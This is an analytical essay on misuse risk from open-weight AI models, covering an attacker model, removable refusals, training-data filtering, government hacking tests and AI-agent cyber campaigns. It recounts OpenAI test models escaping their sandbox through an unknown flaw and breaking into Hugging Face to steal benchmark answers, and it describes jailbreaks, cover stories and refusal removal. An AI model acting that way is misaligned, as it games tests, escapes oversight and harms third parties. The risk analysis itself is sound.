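One argument for alarm doesn't require any single attacker to be very dangerous. Suppose that *N* people each try to cause a catastrophe, independently of one another, and each succeeds with probability *p*. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*, so they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

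1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the total risk is about 10% with 1,000 attackers and 63% with 10,000. While the total risk is small, a release that doubles the number of capable attackers nearly doubles it. These inputs are illustrative, and there are reasons to doubt all of them.

*N* includes only people who try to attack, and few people intend to. If one in 100,000 of a million users attacks, there are ten attackers and the total risk is 0.1%. At that rate, it would take 100 million users to reach 1,000 attackers. The American Terrorism Study, a database that Zhang uses, contains 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016, or about 37 a year, and hardly any involved an attempt to kill millions. Polls described in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults affected by cyber incidents, even as access to AI widened. Such polls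 can't detect a change in the risk of a rare disaster, however. More people may also try to attack if AI makes a plan that once looked hopeless seem feasible.

Most attackers also lack the skill and materials. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme, and the attack killed fewer than 20 people. Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from a text. If 9,900 of 10,000 attackers have no chance because they lack a laboratory, the remaining 100 produce a total risk of only about 1%. The objection is weaker for hacking, which needs no laboratory and gives an attacker quick feedback on what works.

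The assumption of independence makes an even bigger difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can help with the hardest step, in which case each attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Otherwise, they all fail. Each attacker's average chance is still 1 in 10,000, but with 10,000 attackers the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10% instead of 63%. The expected number of catastrophes is one in both versions, because the bad case would produce about ten. In practice, governments would respond to the first and probably prevent some of the rest. But attackers can also learn from one another, and a successful one might publish a method for others to copy.

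The formula gives the total risk, not the risk a release adds. Major powers already have the laboratories, weapons experts and hacking units that a model might partly replace, so counting them among the *N* is little help in estimating the risk added by open weights. Smaller states may gain more. Zhang notes that Anthropic could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Private attackers may also already have some chance of success without the model. If 1,000 of them each had a 1 in 20,000 chance and a model doubled it, the total risk would rise from 4.9% to 9.5%, and the release would account for about half of the new total.

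These objections show that a large number of downloads doesn't by itself mean a large risk, but a few competent attackers could still create one. If ten attackers each had about a 1% chance of succeeding, the total risk would be about 10%. The risk therefore depends on how many people have all of the intent, skill and materials needed, and on how much a model improves their chances.

### Which groups gain most

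Zhang, who wrote the taxonomy as a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. The lowest level of skill with AI covers people who can only write prompts. Higher levels cover people who can run their own copy of a model, build tools around it or retrain its weights, and the top level covers people who invent new methods.

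The levels for money come from the costs of past operations in 2026 dollars, and they can be set against the prices above:

| Budget | Past operation | AI access within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP, 2010 (at most $75) | 100 million V4 Pro tokens |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted train bombings in Germany, 2006 | A gaming computer, or Kimi K3 on rented H100s for a week |
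| $50,000 to $1 million | September 11 attacks (about $900,000) | Four H100s, enough for V4 Flash |
| $1 million to $10 million | Campaigns by the Conti ransomware group | 32 H100s, enough for Kimi K3 |
| Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme (about $69 million) | Several such clusters |

Zhang draws on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. People with budgets of that size could already afford closed models, so low prices alone change little for them. Open weights matter to them mainly because no company can cut off their access.

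Judging by the attributes Zhang describes, small criminal groups probably gain the most in hacking, though Zhang does not rank groups by how much they gain. In Zhang's example, five people with between $50,000 and $1 million can build tools around a model but know little about their targets. A model can supply that knowledge, and they can afford to run a good one privately. But these groups want money, and a global catastrophe would rarely earn them any.

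For a catastrophe that kills millions, a lone expert is more worrying. Zhang's other example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who has a university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000. This person can't buy the hardware for Kimi K3 but can easily pay for tokens. They need little teaching, and Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps them plan and organise the work instead. Such people are very rare, but one of them may have a better chance of success than thousands of novices.

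A rich group like Aum Shinrikyo would gain secrecy and the ability to retrain the model. Thirty-two H100s would have cost about 2% of what it spent on sarin. Novices are by far the most numerous and have the most to learn from a model, but most would still lack a laboratory, materials and practice. Major powers would gain the least, since they can build or buy what they need.

A safety test therefore estimates *p* only for the kind of attacker its designers had in mind. Magic, an American AI company, was unusually specific about this in its 2024 policy, which described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million worth of computing. When Zhang reviewed such policies in April 2026, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little about which attackers worried them.

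## What safeguards survive once the weights are downloaded

The third premise of the case for alarm, that safeguards do not hold once an actor has the weights, is truer of some safeguards than others. Filters on a developer's servers do not apply to downloaded copies, and downloaders can remove trained refusals. It is harder to add knowledge that a model never learned. In autumn 2026, Moonshot and Tencent both cut hacking material from their training data before they published new weights.

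### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

The main service-level safeguard is usually a classifier, a separate, smaller program that reads each request and reply and blocks those that look dangerous. The developer's staff also watch for suspicious accounts and close them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that developers cannot apply monitoring, classifiers or bans universally once the weights are public.

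A trained refusal is part of the model's weights. Late in training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, which adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the most likely reply. This mostly changes what the model tends to write rather than what it learned earlier, so a model that declines to explain something may still store the explanation. Anyone who can alter the weights can undo the tendency to refuse, and UK AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible. Most attackers don't need the skill to do this themselves, because one person can publish an altered copy for everyone else.

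A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the weights never store it. The model then can't reveal the material even if it doesn't refuse the request. To restore the missing knowledge, someone has to find the material and either train the model on it or include it with the request.

| Safeguard | Comes with the weights? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, monitoring and account bans | No | Work only on servers that the developer or a host controls |
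| Trained refusals | Yes | Users can remove them, and the ability remains underneath |
| Missing knowledge | Yes | Users can supply the knowledge, or the model may work it out |

Many users of the largest models access them through a hosting company instead of downloading the weights, and the host can install its own filters. One such filter is Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. But each host decides whether to use a filter, and customers can switch hosts. People who run the weights on their own chips face only the filters they choose to install.

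### Why nobody can recall or patch a release

Closed models also have many weaknesses in their safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on many different requests. Researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in tests of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Unlike developers of open-weight models, xAI and Google can repair their models for every user at once, because all requests go to servers they control.

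A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't fix it remotely. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it. Most users of ordinary software eventually install security fixes because the flaws endanger them. A flaw in a model's refusals mainly endangers other people, and the users who want to exploit it are the most likely to keep the old version.

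Developers can't legally recall the weights either. The Apache 2.0 licence describes its grant of rights as perpetual and irrevocable, and the MIT licence lets every recipient pass copies on. By the time a developer regrets a release, other people have usually published compressed and fine-tuned versions under their own names.

A model can also become more dangerous after release, as users build better tools around it, give it more tokens to work with and train it further. A bigger token budget alone made GPT-5.3 Codex much better at long hacking tasks. Results from tests before release are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of what a model will eventually be able to do. UK AISI has warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

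Publishing a model's weights too early is much harder to correct than publishing them too late, because the developer can't take them back. Short delays do little harm by comparison. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

Releasing weights is irreversible, but its effects need not be permanent. DeepSeek's R1 is still available, but few attackers would choose it now that much stronger models cost so little. Old weights also become less useful for hacking as defenders fix the flaws those weights can find. This is less reassuring in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

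### What GLM-5.2 refused

In July 2026, CAISI tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a downloader would get them. It took the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers and added no filters. It tested the American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, including classifiers where the developer uses them.

In one test, CAISI gave models 30 requests for help with hacking, such as sabotage and evading common defences, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then repeated the requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still complied with only a small share, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

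On ten tasks from ExploitBench, by contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused. These tasks give the model up to 300 messages to build an attack on the Chrome browser, without telling it that the purpose is criminal. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. This result matters more for misuse than the previous one, because real attackers have little reason to announce their intentions. But security teams also build exploits, to check which flaws are serious, and a model that refused all such requests would be less useful for defence, so the result isn't simply a failure on Z.ai's part.

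In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result is evidence of how readily GLM-5.2 answers such questions, but only weak evidence of how much its answers would help someone build a weapon.

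Some of the American advantage may come from classifiers, which an American developer couldn't attach to published weights either. The comparison therefore shows how the two products differ as people get them, which is what matters to an attacker choosing between them, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its refusals badly. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

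Resistance to agent hijacking is one safeguard that will probably last, because it protects the person running the model, who has no motive to remove it. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document so that a model working for somebody else carries them out. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also withstood more rounds of an automated search for new attacks than other open models did, though fewer than the American models.

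SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses AI risks, also tested GLM-5.2. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those useful for both legitimate and harmful work). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 match CAISI's on hacking tasks without a malicious label. They seem to differ on biology, where CAISI saw some refusals, but the questions were different, and a dual-use task gives a model less reason to refuse than an overtly sensitive question.

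UK AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its evaluations of recent open models, although DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network.

These findings mean that the capability lag depends on whether an attacker can get past closed models' safeguards. CAISI tested closed models with their service-level safeguards switched off, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench to GLM-5.2's 21%. The public can't buy Opus 4.8 without those safeguards. For an attacker they stop, GLM-5.2 is the more capable model available, so the lag is zero or less. As SaferAI's Henry Papadatos put it, "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". But the hacker in Addis Ababa got past closed safeguards with a cover story, so he would have gained much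 less from GLM-5.2 than someone the safeguards had stopped.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can undo refusals, a developer who wants a lasting safeguard has to change what the model knows. The main research on this is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that subject and no worse on unrelated ones. They still lacked most of this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text, so filtering was over ten times as resistant to such training as earlier safeguards added after the main training.

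The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. They were also tiny by current standards, with about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A larger model might be able to use the general biology left in its training data to infer more of what the filter removed.

Moonshot AI brought filtering to a leading open model in October 2026. It had noticed that its models got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it scaled up the later stages of training, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. It traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between the initial training on general text and the final tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. The company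 removed the security material and security tasks but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot trained two versions using the same recipe, one with the security data and one without. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the company's internal test, which uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program and retrieve a hidden string. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the version trained without it solved 81.0%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

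The filter therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. This effect is small compared with the progress since K3. Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57 percentage points, and filtering reduced that gain by about a sixth.

The three attempts also matter. If a model succeeds on any one attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in three with probability

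1 − (1 − *p*)³.

A score of 90.5% then corresponds to a *p* of about 54%, and 81.0% to about 43%. The filtered version would reach 89% with a fourth attempt and 94% with a fifth, so on these assumptions one or two extra attempts make up for everything the filter removed. Real attempts are not fully independent, since some tasks may be beyond the filtered version however often it tries, so an attacker would probably need somewhat more attempts than this. Moonshot also chose flaws that were already known and told the model roughly where to look, so a score of 81% does not mean that the model can break into four out of five programs.

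Moonshot's filter also came late in training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original training data. *Deep Ignorance* filtered data from the start of training and tested whether the ignorance lasted when somebody tried to reverse it. Nobody has published such a test of K3.1 Pro, and Antipov notes that it is unclear how hard it would be for outsiders to restore the lost ability.

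Moonshot aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and judged that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because those closed models have filters and account bans, and a downloaded K3.1 Pro has neither.

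Tencent filtered more broadly for Hy4, which it announced on 4 November, limiting the model's security training to "defensive" material. It removed exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Tencent's own security specialists then tested Hy4, found no sign of a raised risk of hacking and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026).

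This is weaker evidence for filtering than Moonshot's comparison. A model can do badly at hacking because of a filter or because it is generally weaker, and the only way to tell which is to compare it with a version trained without the filter. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, just over a quarter of K3.1 Pro's total.

The open release also limits what Tencent's filter can achieve. Tencent published the weights on 20 November under the Apache 2.0 licence, together with a safety evaluation card and resources for fine-tuning (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026). A hospital can use those resources to adapt the model to its records, but someone else can use them to teach it what Tencent left out. Tencent had also released a preview of Hy4 with the same number of parameters on 28 August (Caixin, *Tencent Unveils Larger AI Model in Bid to Close Gap With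 Rivals*, 2026). Any hacking skill in the preview remains available even if Tencent removed it from the final version.

### Whether filtering suits hacking as well as biology

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is separate from the useful knowledge, but in hacking much of the knowledge is both. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice where the programmer made a wrong assumption, try an input and work out why the program crashed. A programmer fixing the same flaw does nearly all of this too. Moonshot removed the security data but kept the programming data, and its model's score fell by less than ten points, which is what one would expect if most of a model's attacking skill comes from ordinary programming.

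A developer could remove more of the ability, but that could weaken the models' coding, which is one of the main things customers want from them. It would also hurt defenders, because security teams routinely do penetration testing and reverse engineering. Moonshot defends leaving some of the ability in place because it helps organisations check old, unaudited code. Even Tencent's narrower selection includes work that is useful to attackers. Tencent says in its press release that it prioritises proof-of-concept work within the defensive data, but attackers also start with a proof of concept, a small program that shows a flaw is real by triggering it.

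Models can also rediscover missing hacking techniques by trial and error, because a model with a computer can run an attack, see it fail and try again within seconds. In biology, the equivalent feedback comes from laboratory work that takes days or weeks and needs a person to carry it out, so a gap in a model's knowledge is more likely to persist. Hazardous information is also easier to isolate in biology, since much of it is in specialised literature that a model doesn't need in order to be good at programming, law or most of medicine. Researchers working on vaccines and outbreaks would notice the loss, but they are a much smaller group than programmers.

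This advantage may shrink as models improve. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reports that Vince Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned in November that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology, bringing faster drug discovery but also risks of bioweapons and new pandemics. Tencent rated Hy4 well below high-risk levels. If future models get their biological skill mainly from general scientific reasoning, as Kimi got its hacking skill from general programming, removing a specialised literature will achieve less than it did in *Deep Ignorance*.

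Filtering also hinders novices most, since they don't know what is missing and couldn't judge a replacement if they found one. A trained microbiologist can give the model the relevant papers, and filtering out biothreat text leaves the model's ability to help with planning and troubleshooting largely intact.

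## Cyberattacks with open models, in tests and in practice

Hacking is the dangerous field with the most evidence about open models, because government institutes have tested them on simulated targets and attackers have used AI agents against real ones. In the tests, a leading open model sometimes took over a small, poorly defended company network without human help. In autumn 2026, security agencies reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. At least one large campaign used a DeepSeek model, but most official warnings don't name a model, and none describes harm close to a global catastrophe.

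### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking skills. They used The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack, and ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They switched off the service-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure those models' full ability.

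| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to the final stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten runs. It averaged 17 steps across all ten, and about 15 in the nine it didn't complete. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten runs. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

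ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of building an attack. The model first has to make the browser run the faulty code and crash. It then has to use the flaw to read and write memory at will and redirect the program. In the final stage, arbitrary code execution, the browser runs whatever code the attacker chooses. K3 never reached the final stage, so its 32% score comes entirely from earlier ones. A partial exploit can save an expert some work, but a novice couldn't use it.

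The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests. US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of exploit writing. If this explanation is right, the filters on closed models also limit the hacking ability of open models trained on their outputs. But K3.1 Pro later did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own exploit tasks, even though its training data was filtered.

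### What the simulation leaves out

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company would be. It has no human defenders or defensive software, it does not penalize a model for setting off an alarm, and it was designed to have a path to the end.

The lack of alarms in the simulation matters most when an attacker can try again. If K3 succeeds in one run out of ten, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs. Every run in the simulation starts afresh, but a real company might notice the first failure, close the hole and lock the attacker out. The simulation also skips the initial break-in.

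In other ways, the test understates the danger. K3 worked alone and could use at most 100 million tokens per run, whereas a human attacker can step in when the model gets stuck and pay for a longer attempt. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that in one real intrusion in October, AI agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone, 14 times the test's limit.

### Stronger models since July

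In August, a few weeks after K3 failed to complete an exploit, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws through practice in controlled environments. Axios reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. These are Z.ai's own figures, but researchers at Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help.

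GLM-5.3 is also small enough for a well-funded criminal group to run privately. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of K3's and close to that of DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that UK AISI has built. The test network has no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), so one of the main objections to The Last Ones does not apply to this result. If the two are closed models and the usual lag of four to seven months holds, an open model will match them between April and July 2027.

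### Attacks on real organisations

In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported the warning alongside the release of GLM-5.2, but described it as a warning about AI models in general.

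Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some only had to claim that they wanted to protect their company. But Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was still poor, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

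New programs called agentic frameworks then supplied some of that skill by letting a language model plan and carry out an attack. The operator sets a goal, and the framework splits it into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to select the next step, often against many targets at once. ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing a company's own defences, came out in July. Attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

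Microsoft found that a Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX in an attack on customers of the software supplier ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

The security company CrowdStrike described a second campaign by a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations over 11 days in October, with one person directing a hierarchy of AI agents. It broke deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The agents avoided machines that ran detection software, which suggests that ordinary defences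 still deter them.

Reports differ on how often the campaign succeeded. The Hacker News reported that the attackers planted malware at nine organisations, less than 5% of the targets. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) put the number of compromised targets at 140. The two figures may reflect different definitions of a compromise. All the findings come from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, and neither CrowdStrike nor the early press coverage cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

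*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November. The agency blamed the spread of agentic frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers offer unauthorised access to hosted models. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

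The FBI warned on 5 December that such campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. It did not identify the attackers or the victims, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations, but gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

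### Which attacks used Chinese open models

Reports of these attacks usually name the framework, which is a separate program from the model that does the reasoning. An attacker can connect the same framework to different models.

| Attack or warning | Framework | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government, reported in August | Open-source agents | Not given | Axios |
| ConnectWise customers, reported in October | ARTEX | Not given | The Hacker News |
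| Vapor Panda campaign, October | ARTEX | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Bot Mutiny, Trent |
| NCSC report, 24 November | ARTEX and five others | "Open models" or resold access | Martin |
| FBI warning, 5 December | Mainly ARTEX | Not given | The Hacker News |

Only the Vapor Panda campaign has been publicly linked to a named Chinese model, but the role of open weights in it is uncertain. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) lists "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which could mean DeepSeek's hosted service or a downloaded copy. A Chinese espionage group could probably have used a Chinese model even if DeepSeek had never published its weights. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a DeepSeek model is useful for real attacks, but it does little to show that the open release made them possible.

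The NCSC's statement links attacks more directly to open-weight models. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so some of the attackers the NCSC describes very likely used Chinese ones. But the NCSC also listed resold access as an alternative, so some of these attacks would have gone ahead without any open model.

Public cases probably overstate the share of attacks that use closed models, so missing attributions don't show that attackers rarely use open ones. A company that hosts a model can search its logs for abuse and publish what it finds, but a model on an attacker's own machine leaves no such logs. CrowdStrike could read Vapor Panda's agent transcripts because one of the group's servers intermittently exposed them, a mistake more careful attackers would avoid.

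The history of ARTEX also shows that a takedown achieves little. After reports of abuse, the framework disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A later web survey found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and security teams. Taking down published model weights would probably achieve just as little.

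### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known defensive use of a Chinese open model came in July 2026, when AI agents that turned out to be American models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must write attacks that exploit real software flaws. It reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left its usual classifiers off. The models worked in a closed environment whose only outside connection was a program for fetching software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers from its production database.

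According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and the company shut them out two days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. From there the agents collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered public models. Hugging Face didn't yet know who was behind the attack. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July.

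Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. To work out what the agents had done, staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff had tried a model from a leading American company. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Within hours, staff had a timeline and a list of stolen credentials, work that the company estimated would usually take days.

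Hugging Face credits the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis, and it has not named the models in its detection system. Its staff fixed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, overstated the model's part by calling it the company's "unlikely rescuer".

The incident still supports part of the case for openness. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 immediately, without asking a provider for permission, and the company's passwords and attack data never left its own systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

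Companies can also avoid these refusals without open weights if they arrange fuller access to hosted models before an emergency. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams such access. But a company using a hosted model would still have to share the stolen credentials with the model's provider. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, though it wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones.

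### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Open models also help defenders in other ways. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws in software that includes the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of these were critical or high in severity. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A small company can run the same models on its private code without showing it to anyone.

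Attackers can gain more than defenders even when AI speeds up both. Suppose that attackers begin to exploit a flaw *A* days after it becomes public, and that a company installs the fix after *D* days. The company is exposed for

*D* − *A* days,

or not at all if it patches first. In an invented example, attackers once needed 30 days and the company 40, which left it exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts these times to 2 days and 20 days, the exposure rises to 18 days, although the company has halved its response time. To be no worse off than before, it would have to patch within 12 days.

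Attackers can use a new model as soon as it comes out, while defenders often have to test a fix, schedule downtime or wait for a supplier. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The FBI wants organisations to automate at least the first response. It advises letting systems revoke stolen credentials and isolate infected machines without waiting for approval, with staff reviewing those steps afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Otherwise, a three-hour break-in at night could be over before anyone reads the alert.

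Defenders have some advantages. Current agents produce sudden bursts of traffic and rapid automated scanning that monitoring software can spot, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect. Defenders can also search their own source code for flaws before releasing the software, whereas outsiders can search it only if it is public. An organisation that has already fixed the familiar weaknesses leaves a fast attacker much less to exploit.

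These advantages matter more over years than over months, and organisations with old equipment and few security staff will be the last to benefit.

### From cybercrime to global catastrophe

To cause a global catastrophe that kills millions, whether deliberately or by accident, hackers would probably have to cut off power, water or medical care in several countries for weeks or months. This would take far more than an increase in thefts, because they would have to enter many organisations at once, reach the computers that control physical equipment, and do damage that could not be repaired quickly.

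There is good evidence that AI agents can attack many organisations at once. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. In the ConnectWise case, one supplier's software gave the attackers a route to many customers, which can multiply the damage from an attack. Both campaigns were broad but not very destructive, because the attackers wanted access and information.

Evidence about attacks on industrial control systems is weaker. The machines that open valves or switch power lines are often on separate networks from office computers, and an attacker has to understand the equipment to do lasting harm. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Closed models have improved a great deal since then. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's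 critical infrastructure within two years. The incidents CISA handled included some at infrastructure organisations, but an attacker who breaks into a power company's office computers would still have to do much more to cause a blackout.

None of the reported attacks shows that AI can cause damage that persists despite repairs. Most outages end within hours or days because operators can often restore computers from backups or run equipment by hand. To cause mass death, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or keep breaking back in faster than engineers could recover, and do so in many places at once. The wave of outages at American agencies in autumn 2026 is poor evidence of such an ability, because officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

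Criminals and spies also have little motive to cause a catastrophe, because criminals need victims who can pay and spies need networks that keep working. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals. A state at war might want to shut down an enemy's power grid, but major powers gain the least from open weights.

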